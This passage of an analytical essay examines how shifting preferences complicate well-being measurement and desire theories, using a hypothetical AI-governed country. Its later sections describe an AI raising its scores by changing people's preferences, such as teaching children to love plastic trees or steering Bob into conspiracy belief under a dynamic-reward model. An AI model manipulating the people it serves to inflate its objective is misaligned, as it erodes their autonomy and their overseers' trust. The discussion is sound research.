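Suppose Solveig rates her life 7 in both 2026 and 2036, but in 2036 she says her life in 2026 was a 9. If her scale has shifted by a constant amount, her satisfaction on the old scale has fallen from 7 to 7 + (7 − 9) = 5. If the scale has stretched or shrunk from a fixed zero, it has fallen to 7 × 7/9 ≈ 5.4. Both results imply that she is worse off, although her rating did not change.

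With this correction, Americans' satisfaction rose substantially between 1959 and 2008, though how closely it tracked national income depended on which version of the correction Prati and Senik used. Reported satisfaction around the world barely moved in 2020, when more than half of humanity was under lockdown, but corrected satisfaction fell. Ukrainians gave about the same average answer in 2023 as in 2018, but the correction shows a significant loss from the Russian invasion. It is hard to believe that Ukrainians were as satisfied during the war as before it, so some correction of this kind seems necessary.

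How large it should be is much less clear, because it relies on memory. *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, a 2022 paper by Prati and Senik, compared remembered and original answers from more than 60,000 adults in the United States, France, Britain and Germany. Happy people remembered more improvement than their earlier answers showed, and unhappy people remembered more decline. Prati and Senik treated the gap between remembered and original answers as memory bias in that paper. In their 2026 paper, they subtract an average memory error, which they assume doesn't grow with time, and treat the rest of the gap as scale shift. They acknowledge that nobody has yet separated a hedonic treadmill from a shifting scale.

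Norland's statistics office could add the question about the past at little cost and publish the corrected score next to the ordinary one. If the two diverge, something other than living conditions is probably affecting the scores. But the corrected score would make a poor objective, since the AI could raise it by persuading people that the past was terrible.

### How well people foresee their own changes

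Norland might try to avoid outdated values by asking citizens what they expect to want in the future. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), an influential study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, suggests that citizens would predict this poorly. Most participants came through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds, because both concern the decade between 30 and 40.

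At every age, people predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older reported over the past ten. This was true of personality (7,519 people), of the importance they gave to ten values such as success and security (2,717), and of their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby (7,130). For values and favourites, the gap was smaller among older people but didn't disappear. In another experiment, with 170 people, one group said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while another group would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

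Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves instead of measuring how much they had changed. The researchers had checked the memories against measured change for personality, but not for values or favourites. They used an American survey that had tested 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. The similarity between the two results was 0.52, where 1 means no change. In the researchers' own sample, the similarity was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. So people seem to have remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, although the two samples filled in different questionnaires.

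A second objection, made by the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg and reported by Berreby for the website Big Think, is that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose you think each of your five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. Your best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so you answer "same" five times, even though you expect two of the five to change. This weakens the result about favourites considerably. The objection doesn't affect a smaller follow-up, in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed or would change "as a person". Those predicting again expected less change than older people reported.

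Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, later tested the illusion using ratings from 2,390 Americans, who said how satisfied they expected to be in ten years and rated their satisfaction again about nine years later. About 36% had expected too little change, 26% too much, and 38% were right.

The original researchers, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), analysed the same survey and came to the opposite conclusion in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*. Average satisfaction hardly changed over the whole period, but individuals' satisfaction rose or fell by more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, agreed that the changes were larger than predicted (0.97 points on average, compared with a predicted 0.82), but replied that their direction also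 matters. People in their thirties, forties and fifties expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies expected too much decline.

Neither side says much about noise, which could explain a good deal of the difference between 0.82 and 0.97. In this survey, answers nine years apart had a correlation of 0.52, hardly lower than the 0.5 to 0.7 that Fabian cites for answers at most two weeks apart. Much of the measured change may therefore not have been lasting. Noise increases the difference between two interviews but affects predictions less, because people rate their present satisfaction and predict their future satisfaction in the same interview. Even people who foresaw every real change in their lives would then seem to have predicted too little change.

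Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, provide some support for this suspicion. They followed 155 American students for a year and another 203 for four months around their graduation. The students generally underestimated how much they would change and, to a lesser degree, how much they had changed. Of the six measures, only a ten-item personality questionnaire didn't fit this pattern. It was more reliable than the five-item version: scores taken two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.92, against 0.80 for the shorter one. One exception proves little, but we would expect it if noise had inflated the change on the other measures.

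The same study found that people mostly fail to foresee changes for the worse. Students whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a gain of nearly 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, but lost 12 on average. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of almost 8 points and gained 13.

People probably underestimate how much they will change, though by less than the 2013 study suggests. Norland's citizens today are therefore poor at predicting what they will want in 2056. Their predictions will resemble what they want now, with some improvements.

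### Choosing who gets a kidney

Norland could also estimate its weights by asking citizens to choose between concrete cases, such as a younger patient and one who has waited longer. Researchers already train AI models on such choices, but they usually ask people only once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's choices stay the same.

Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features: dependent children, years of life to gain, daily drinks before the diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, hours of work they could do after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. The full study had five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spread over up to two weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least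 three sessions and passed every attention check.

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the hardest, four favoured each. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often in the harder cases.

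The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. The further apart two sessions were, the less the person's two models agreed, although the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12). The 147 participants whose answers and models were both relatively stable tended to rely more and more on the features they cared about most. Another 153, whose answers and models were both unstable, used many features throughout and kept changing the weights.

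This instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The difference was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices, but that model made more errors than the single-person networks in every group. The researchers also trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. In three out of four of these tests, errors in the least stable group increased with the number of comparisons since training.

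Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow "legitimate" changes in preferences, such as those that come from further reflection, and to ignore the effects of tiredness or inattention. The two can't always be told apart in their data, because a participant who uses fewer features in the last session may have worked out what matters to her or may just want to finish.

They argue that the switching isn't just random noise, because people switched more in cases they found difficult. This argument seems too quick. In the standard model of such choices, which they use themselves, the chance of choosing patient A is

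P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is how much higher a priority the person gives to A than to B. Somebody whose values never change will still choose B 6% of the time when d is 2.75, and 20% of the time when d is 1.39. Fixed values plus a constant amount of noise would therefore produce the same pattern of more switching in hard cases. An AI that knew this person's values perfectly would still mispredict one in five of her hard choices, which would be no reason to retrain it.

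The growing disagreement between sessions is better evidence that something really changed, though the effect over those days was small. Changes over years could be much larger, and people who make real decisions about transplants may be more consistent than members of the public judging imaginary patients.

Norland could borrow the most useful part of the design by asking citizens the same question twice within a session and again a year later. People who change their answer within half an hour are unlikely to have changed their values, so the rate of switching within a session measures the noise. If they switch more often between sessions a year apart, the excess suggests a real change. To find out whether that change is legitimate, the office would have to ask people for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues also recommend.

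### From luck to inner feeling

The idea that a survey tries to measure can change over centuries. The ancient Greek word *eudaimonia*, often translated as happiness, combines "good" with *daimon*, a god or guiding spirit. Early Greek writers treated happiness as something the gods gave or withheld. Socrates thought people could partly control it through education. Aristotle agreed that effort and virtue matter but thought they were not enough. His example was Priam, the king of Troy, who lived virtuously and then lost his family, his friends and his city in a war.

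In *Concepts of happiness across time and cultures*, Oishi, Graham and colleagues (2013) found that dictionaries across countries and periods most often defined happiness as good luck and favourable circumstances. In American English, they found, definitions about pleasant inner feelings replaced this older meaning. They collected dictionary definitions of happiness from 30 countries, and two assistants scored how prominent luck or good fortune was in each. They also compared editions of Webster's American dictionary from 1850 onwards, presidents' State of the Union addresses since 1790, and the use of "happy nation" and "happy person" in books since 1800.

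The Norwegian dictionary that Oishi and colleagues used defines *lykke* (happiness) first as destiny and luck, then as good living conditions, and only then as a deep and lasting feeling of enjoyment. A Norwegian and an American asked about happiness may therefore be answering slightly different questions, and so may two Americans living a century apart.

Dictionaries are better evidence of what a word meant than of what people wanted. Americans in 1850 may have cared just as much about inner feelings but used another word for them. Editors also revise entries slowly, so the dates are rough. But a change that lasts for generations and also appears in other kinds of text isn't noise, and it affects what Norland's score measures. If Norlanders in 1900 thought of happiness as good circumstances and their great-grandchildren think of it as a mood, a long series of answers to "Are you happy?"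 measures two different things.

Ideas of happiness also differ between countries today. *Happiness around the world*, a study of 63 countries, notes that most cross-cultural research has used a Western measure, which treats happiness as an excited and self-centred emotion. It contrasts this with research from Japan, where happiness also includes harmony and connection with others. The psychologist Kuba Krys and colleagues go further and argue that wanting as much happiness as possible is more typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies than of others. If they are right, the best answer for some people on a scale from 0 to 10 is below 10, and an AI that raised a citizen from 8 to 10 might take her past the life she considers ideal.

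### Values that change between generations

The best-known explanation of why societies change their values comes from the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart. From the 1970s on, he argued that people who grow up without money or safety tend to put income and order first for the rest of their lives, while people who grow up secure take these things for granted and care more about free choice, self-expression and quality of life. Under this theory, because people form these priorities when young, values change mainly as one generation replaces another, decades after a country has become rich. If Norland made all its citizens secure, it could therefore expect their children to reject some of the weights it had used to do so.

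In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared 76 countries using the World Values Survey, which Inglehart helped to found and which has run since 1981. They found that countries had grown further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from the rest. Countries in the same region had become more alike. If security alone explained these changes, countries should become more alike as they grow richer. Religion, politics and neighbours presumably matter as well as income, so Norland can't look at a richer country to find out what its own citizens will want.

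Some values change much faster than Inglehart's theory would suggest. In a 1996 Gallup poll, 27% of Americans said the law should recognise same-sex marriages and 68% said it should not. By 2023, 71% were in favour. Suppose that people who had reached adulthood or moved to the country since 1996 made up 45% of adults in 2023, and that 85% of them were in favour. They would account for about 38 of the 71 percentage points. The other 33 would have to come from the remaining adults, about 60% of whom would have been in favour. Any plausible figures would imply that a great many people changed their minds.

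Successive polls moved in the same direction for most of that period, which rules out noise, and the question is concrete enough that the answers are unlikely to have changed meaning. The figures don't show why people changed their minds. Some may have heard better arguments or learned that a friend was gay, while others may have gone along with the people around them. Polling also can't establish whether the later view is better, because that is a moral question.

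Governments also change what they measure, and they sometimes explain why. Britain tracks 59 well-being indicators. At a United Nations event in July 2026, speakers said the Covid-19 pandemic had led to significant changes in the list, with more attention to inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care. Britons may have started to value care more when schools and day centres closed. Or they may have valued it all along, and officials noticed only then that the old list left it out. If Britons' values changed, the weights should change from 2020 onwards. If the old list was incomplete, the earlier scores were wrong too, and the statistics office should correct them.

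## Whose preferences count when preferences change

Applying new weights from the year people's values change works well enough for describing the past. It helps less with decisions whose effects last for decades, because people may want something else by the time they live with the results.

Marit, a 30-year-old Norlander, can settle in her home village near her parents or take a job that will keep her travelling. She now cares most about her family, but she expects to care more about travel and solitude by 60. On a desire theory, the better life for her is the one that better fulfils her desires. Marit ranks the two lives differently at 30 and at 60, so unless her preferences at one age have more authority than those at the other, there may be no single answer to which life is better for her.

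### Brandt's argument

The American philosopher Richard Brandt thought that this problem was fatal to desire theories. He was still defending one in 1979 and had given it up by 1982, as Heathwood recounts in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a desire theory, making a person's life go as well as possible means fulfilling their desires as much as possible.
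2. People's desires about the same thing change. They may want it beforehand, dislike it when it comes and regret it afterwards.
3. To add up fulfilment over a life, we therefore need a rule for how much the desires of each period count.
4. No such rule gives acceptable answers.
5. So the goal of maximising a person's desire satisfaction is unintelligible.

Two of Heathwood's examples support the fourth step. All his life, a man has wanted rock music at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party he comes to prefer easy listening, and the change is lasting. If all his desires count, the band should play rock to a man who no longer wants to hear it. Counting only present desires also fails. Someone who wants to play pushpin, a simple game, for one more day and will then want poetry for the rest of her life gains little from a permanent supply of pushpin.

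A fully informed person can still change their tastes. This counts against the reply that denies the second step on the grounds that fully informed desires would stay the same. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, adds that knowing about a future change in preferences would settle only some conflicts between earlier and later ones. Many desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, a person may want to be married at 50 only if they will still want it then. Other desires are unconditional, as when someone wants to be honest and healthy in old age even if they will have become dishonest and lazy.

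The last step of Brandt's argument seems too strong. Every rule that philosophers have proposed defines a quantity that an AI could try to maximise. If the fourth step is right, the goal is arbitrary rather than unintelligible. That is still a serious problem for Norland, whose designers would have to pick a rule without a good reason for it.

According to a summary by the Social Science Library, Brandt turned to happiness because it allows a coherent account of how to maximise somebody's well-being. How pleasant an hour was doesn't depend on what the person later thinks of it, so pleasures from different years can be added together. But a happiness theory is again open to the experience machine objection, and desire theorists have instead looked for a better rule for which preferences count.

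### Present, concurrent and past desires

The simplest rule counts only what the person wants now, so its result depends on when the AI applies it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. An AI following this rule would sign him up today and, if it could, release him from the agreement when he retired.

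Heathwood's reply to Brandt is to count a desire only if the person has it at the same time as they get what they want. Let uₛ(xₜ) be how well what happens at time t fits what the person wants for that time when asked at time s. Counting every desire gives the sum of uₛ(xₜ) over all pairs of times. Heathwood's rule keeps only the pairs where the two times are the same:

W = Σ uₜ(xₜ)

The rule handles both examples, giving the man easy listening and the pushpin player poetry. It would count each of Marit's years in the village by how much she wants to be there that year.

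This rule has trouble with regret because it doesn't count wishes about the past. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes a man who has planned for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but can't face it on the day. It seems right to let him stay on the ground, but if he will regret it for years, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump.

It also seems to make satisfying a desire no better than replacing it with an equally strong one that the person can satisfy. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, calls this the problem of prudential neutrality. Suppose Marit badly wants a cabin that costs a million crowns, and a ten-thousand-crown course would make her want her present flat just as badly instead. Norland's AI would pay for the course because it is cheaper.

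The opposite question is whether past desires still count. As a young man, Derek Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet, and his desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire. Did he still have some reason to write poems? Brandt thought it strange to base a decision even partly on what one wanted ten years ago. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Parfit has an AI assistant that could push him into poetry, and they doubt that such cases have a definitive best answer.

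A harder case for Brandt is Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one, which suggests that his past values count. Brandt could answer that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal" and we should ignore it, but as Pettigrew points out, Brandt ignores past desires too, so nothing would be left to decide the matter. Pettigrew's own explanation is that Bill's values haven't changed, and that fear is tempting him to act against them. If an atheist were instead moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà*, converted, and then were fatally injured in a car accident on the way home, few people would object to her calling a priest.

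Pettigrew thinks past desires can count for a different reason: earlier selves have made sacrifices. In one example, Blandine gave up evenings with her friends for years to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and decided to study physics, at a university that admitted her because of that work. Pettigrew compares her to Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own hobbies to teach her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni could reasonably give her dead grandmother's wish some weight, so Blandine can reasonably give some weight to the wishes of her earlier self.

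Pettigrew goes further and argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices have a duty to give some weight to the wishes of those who made them. This duty is less convincing within a life than between people. Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice for somebody else, whereas Blandine benefited from her own, unless we take talk of separate selves very literally. Pettigrew takes it fairly literally, and says that we already speak this way when we call somebody "a different person" after a great change.

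### Judging each life by the person who leads it

A person's desires can change because of the choice they make, as well as with time. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, imagines somebody who knows they will prefer being single if they marry, and prefer being married if they stay single.

The preferences a person ends up with can't always guide a choice that will shape them. Bykvist describes a philosopher who can teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If his eventual preferences determine which life is better, the Oxford life is better only if he goes to Oxford, so he can't use those preferences to decide whether to go.

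Bykvist proposes judging each life by how the person would feel about it while leading it, then comparing the results. In this table, positive numbers mean the person likes a life, and negative numbers mean the person dislikes it.

| | Life 1 | Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How she feels if she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| How she feels if she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 in both rows, so a rule based on preferences alone would recommend it. Bykvist instead compares only how she would feel about each life while leading it. She would be indifferent to life 1 (0) and like life 2 (6), so Bykvist recommends life 2.

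Pettigrew's example of two menus makes this easier to accept. The first menu starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer chocolate either way, and only the second menu serves it, but anyone would choose the first because they would love what they ate.

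The method assumes that we can compare one possible self's 6 with another's 8, which is much like comparing two citizens' survey answers. To keep the problem simple, Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant within each life, so he doesn't claim to have solved conflicts between Marit at 30 and Marit at 60. He considers only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and authentic, because otherwise the best life could be the one with the strongest pill. An AI applying the method would need some way to test whether attitudes meet that condition.

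### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew's proposal covers changes over time as well. He treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and treats the present self as making a decision on behalf of the whole group. Each outcome gets the score

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ

Here Uᵢ is how much the self at time i values the outcome, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If the outcomes are uncertain, the person averages these scores, weighting each by how likely they now think the outcome is. He argues that only values need combining, because beliefs at different times are all attempts to get the same facts right, and present beliefs should already include what earlier ones got right.

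In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She values self-direction too much to enjoy police work, but knows that people tend to adopt the values of their profession. Suppose she valued police work at 2 in the past and still does, but would value it at 18 once she got used to it. She would value conservation work at 6 throughout. Police work then scores 2 + 16α, where α is the weight given to her future self, so she should join the police if α is more than a quarter.

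Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on these weights. He suggests giving more weight to selves with whom the present self is closely connected, through sacrifices, shared memories or shared values. With a fixed weight, Fernando's older self would win if he wanted to keep the money strongly enough, perhaps ten times as strongly. With Pettigrew's weights, the older self counts for less as his values move further from Fernando's present ones, so he can't get his way just by having extreme desires.

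The flexibility is attractive for a person deciding how to live, but an AI can't maximise the sum until somebody has chosen the weights, and rationality alone doesn't determine them.

### Experiences nobody can value in advance

The weighted sum also needs a figure for how much the later self will value each outcome. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences nobody can know this figure beforehand. People who have never tasted durian, a fruit that some love and others can't stand, can't learn what it is like from a description. For some people, becoming a parent is similar. They can't know what the bond with their child will be like until they become parents, so they can't know how much they will value being a parent or decide rationally by comparing that value with the value of the alternative.

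The main reply, which Pettigrew and several other philosophers have made, is to treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty. Suppose that 10% of parents value the experience at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Somebody who has no reason to think they are unusual can calculate

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

and decide narrowly against it if they value staying childless at 0.

Paul accepts that people can do this calculation but thinks the resulting decision isn't authentically theirs. They would face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that other parents' experiences are evidence about how one would feel as a parent, so using them is not like deferring to society about right and wrong.

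Pettigrew's answer seems right for a person making their own decision. The figures need careful interpretation, though, because most of the parents in the sample chose to have children, and they are answering with values that parenthood may have given them. Paul's worry is stronger if Norland's AI does the calculation and arranges people's lives accordingly, because then the citizens haven't decided anything. But Paul's work also counts against an AI that keeps people as they are, since such an AI might shield them from experiences that often change people's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites both Paul and Pettigrew against freezing people's preferences.

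### When the choice decides the later values

Suppose Marit's values will change in the same way whatever she does, and she can predict how. She scores plan A, the village, and plan B, the travelling job, out of 10.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 8 | 4 |
| Later values | 2 | 7 |

If earlier values have weight w and later values have weight 1 − w, plan A scores 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, and plan B scores 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w. Plan A wins only if earlier values carry more than five ninths of the weight. With equal weights, plan B wins by 5.5 to 5. Marit's friends may disagree about w, but the value she chooses determines how the plans compare.

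Now suppose that her later values depend on the plan. If she travels, she will come to love travelling, as before. If she stays in the village, she will grow a little bored with it but will like the idea of travelling even less.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | 8 | 4 |
| Later values if she follows plan A | 5 | 3 |
| Later values if she follows plan B | 2 | 7 |

The weights set how much her later values count, but they don't determine what those values are. With equal weights, plan A scores 6.5 to plan B's 3.5 if she later has a villager's values, while plan B scores 5.5 to plan A's 5 if she later has a traveller's values.

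Pettigrew's rule, like Bykvist's, scores each plan by the values it would produce. Plan A then gets (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 and plan B gets (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5, so Marit should stay. Plan A wins whenever her earlier values carry more than a third of the weight. But this result depends on how content Marit would be under each plan. Suppose the employer keeps the job the same but adds a training course that makes travellers so devoted to it that Marit would score it 10 instead of 7. Plan B now wins by 7 to 6.5, and plan A would win only if her earlier values carried more than five ninths of the weight.

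Marit could use Pettigrew's suggestion and give less weight to a self whose values are far from her present ones. If the devoted traveller gets a weight of only 0.2, plan B scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 and loses. This protects her against the training course, but it would equally count against a teacher who gave her a love of mathematics or a friend who made her less selfish. The distance between two sets of values doesn't show whether the change was for a good reason, so to tell the teacher from the training course, she would have to look at how each changes her mind.

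Governments have the same difficulty when they use nudges, policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers approve of it afterwards. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge only because it led to an experience that changed their values.

### From one life to successive generations

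Today's Norlanders can take the place of Marit at 30, and the Norlanders of 2126 can take the place of Marit at 60. Plan A now spends money on village schools and on housing near relatives, and plan B spends it on railways. The tables stay the same. Parliament has to decide how much later values count, and the choice of plan will affect those values, as it did with Marit.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that different views of personal identity support different moral claims. On the view he became known for, what matters is how strongly two selves are connected, such as by memories and beliefs, and this is a matter of degree. Marit at 60 is then a little like another person to Marit at 30, which makes the step from one life to several generations smaller than it looks. The step is still large, because Marit at 60 will remember the village and will probably still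 love her parents, while the Norlanders of 2126 will have no memories of 2026.

If Marit gives up something at 30 and gains more at 60, she has plausibly done well overall. If today's Norlanders gain and those of 2126 lose, the gain and the loss fall on different people, so the question is whether this is fair to them. This also changes which weights are acceptable. Marit may perhaps give less weight to the well-being of a later self whose values she doesn't share, but a parliament that did the same would be discounting the well-being of its citizens' great-grandchildren because they disagreed with it.

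The Norlanders of 2126 also have no say. Fernando at least signed the agreement he regrets when he retires, but they will have signed nothing. Today's Norlanders might reply that their descendants will owe them something for the schools and railways, as Roshni may owe something to her grandmother. Pettigrew's duty to those who made sacrifices resembles principles that H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used to justify taxes for public services. Robert Nozick objected to such principles that you can't give somebody a book and then take their money to pay for it. His objection is strong here, because people can't refuse the country they are born into. Even if the duty exists, it only requires later Norlanders to give their ancestors' wishes some weight, and they could do that and still close the village schools.

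The choice of plan also affects who will exist, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Railways change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After a century, few of the people alive under plan A would also have been born under plan B. Bykvist's method compares two lives of the same person, and he sets aside cases where the person doesn't exist in one of them. Most Norlanders of 2126 would exist under only one of the plans, so his method doesn't cover them.

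Pettigrew discusses a small version of this problem. Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she had that one. Pettigrew concludes that she should wait, because her later selves would be equally content and her present self prefers the healthy child.

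His conclusion is surely right, but his reason works less well for a parliament. It lets the present generation's preferences break the tie, and today's Norlanders may prefer villages only because they grew up in them. A better reason for Deborah to wait is that the second child can expect a longer and healthier life, whatever Deborah prefers. Norland can likewise compare health, freedom from poverty and similar things under each plan, even if different people would live under each. It can't choose between villages and railways by predicting that later generations will be grateful, since most of them would exist only because of the plan parliament chose.

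## When the AI changes the preferences it is meant to satisfy

Norland's AI could change what people alive today want, instead of waiting a century for citizens who are grateful for its choices. Often the easiest change is to make people want less.

### Satisfaction from wanting less

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. A simple desire theory implies that once the fox stops wanting the grapes, it loses nothing by going without them. Elster contrasted the fox, whose wants change without its noticing, with a person who deliberately gives up a hopeless ambition.

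Sen and Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach, saw the same pattern in badly deprived people who learn to want only what seems possible. Nussbaum described malnourished women in southern India who had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. A government that maximised satisfaction would have had a good reason to cancel the programme.

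Martin Krieger, an American planning scholar, asked a similar question about whole societies in a 1973 *Science* article, "What's Wrong with Plastic Trees?" He argued that people learn which landscapes to admire, so they could also learn to enjoy artificial ones, and he suspected that there was very little wrong with this. Suppose Norland's AI can either keep a forest near the capital for 400 million crowns a year, or put up plastic trees for 20 million and spend 30 million teaching children to like them. If the lessons work, people will be equally satisfied with their parks either way, and choosing the plastic trees will leave 350 million crowns for something else. A survey of the same children twenty years later would seem to confirm that the AI chose well.

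Norland's AI would both remove the forest and change people's tastes so that they are content without it. This differs from the fable of the fox and the grapes, where nobody put the grapes out of reach in order to change the fox's tastes.

Calling a preference adaptive can be paternalistic, because it gives outsiders a reason to ignore what a person says she wants. Everybody adapts to limits, and most of us are better off for it. If Solveig, who lost the use of her legs, now prefers chess to hiking, an official who dismisses this as adaptation insults her and is probably wrong about her life. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009, arguing that many are rational and that the test is whether the person endorses them. By contrast, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work,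 care and risk at face value when unequal power has shaped them.

Paternalism is a strong charge against overriding people's preferences, but it does much less to defend an AI that produced those preferences, because Norland can respect a preference without rewarding the AI for creating it. Parliament could build parks for the children who love plastic trees and still refuse to count their contentment as a reason for the budget that removed the forest. Bruckner's test doesn't help here, because an AI that can teach children to love plastic trees can probably also teach them to endorse that love.

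### A reward function that can change

AI researchers usually model a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their "dynamic reward" process has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of states of the world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Each θ in the set Θ is a state of the person's mind, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge what the AI does. T gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, given the current ones and the AI's action, so the AI's actions can change the world, the person, or both. R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step.

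The same action can now have several scores, because the person would judge it differently in different states of mind. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could come to have.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his ordinary self. His scores are as follows.

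| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob now wants the AI never to show him such material, even if he somehow becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he became one, he would want the AI always to show it to him. No policy is best according to both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

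Suppose Bob scores each step according to his preferences at the time, and the designers tell the AI to add up his scores. The first time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, he gives that step −100, because he is not yet a conspiracy theorist. The theory turns him into one, and he gives each later step +100.

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
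| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more steps ahead makes him a conspiracy theorist. Its objective creates an influence incentive, which means that changing Bob's preferences is part of the best way to score well. Carroll and colleagues formally define an objective as having such an incentive if every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

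Bob could give a score of −1,000 instead of −100, and a defender of the objective might say he should if he really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores as well, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Two people's scores can also be identical when we judge their cases differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates the nudge −100. Once she has energy, she rates it 100 and says she would want it even when tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of these cases may not contain enough information to identify the right behaviour. A formula for maximising both people's well-being needs to include information about how each of them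 changes.

In another of the paper's examples, the AI influences a person even though both the ordinary self and the influenced self would rather it did nothing. The ordinary self gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it exerts influence. The influenced self is easier to please and gives 25 and 20 respectively. An AI that maximizes the total score across all steps will exert influence at every step except the last, because 20 points from the influenced self is more than 5 from the ordinary one. The children who learn to love plastic trees are a similar case if the lessons also make them easier to please in general.

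### Planning far ahead, and planning only one step

Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI can score higher by changing the person in many cases besides Bob's. Their theorem covers finite processes with two possible reward functions, in which each action has only one possible result and the person can't change back. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't cover his case.) Each step is scored by the reward function the person has at the time. Let r₀ be the highest long-run average score per step that the AI can reach without ever changing the person, and r₁ an average that it can reach after changing them. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then for a long enough horizon every best policy changes the person.

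The proof works because the cost of the change is limited while the gain keeps growing. If bringing the change about costs C points in total, the net gain over H steps is roughly

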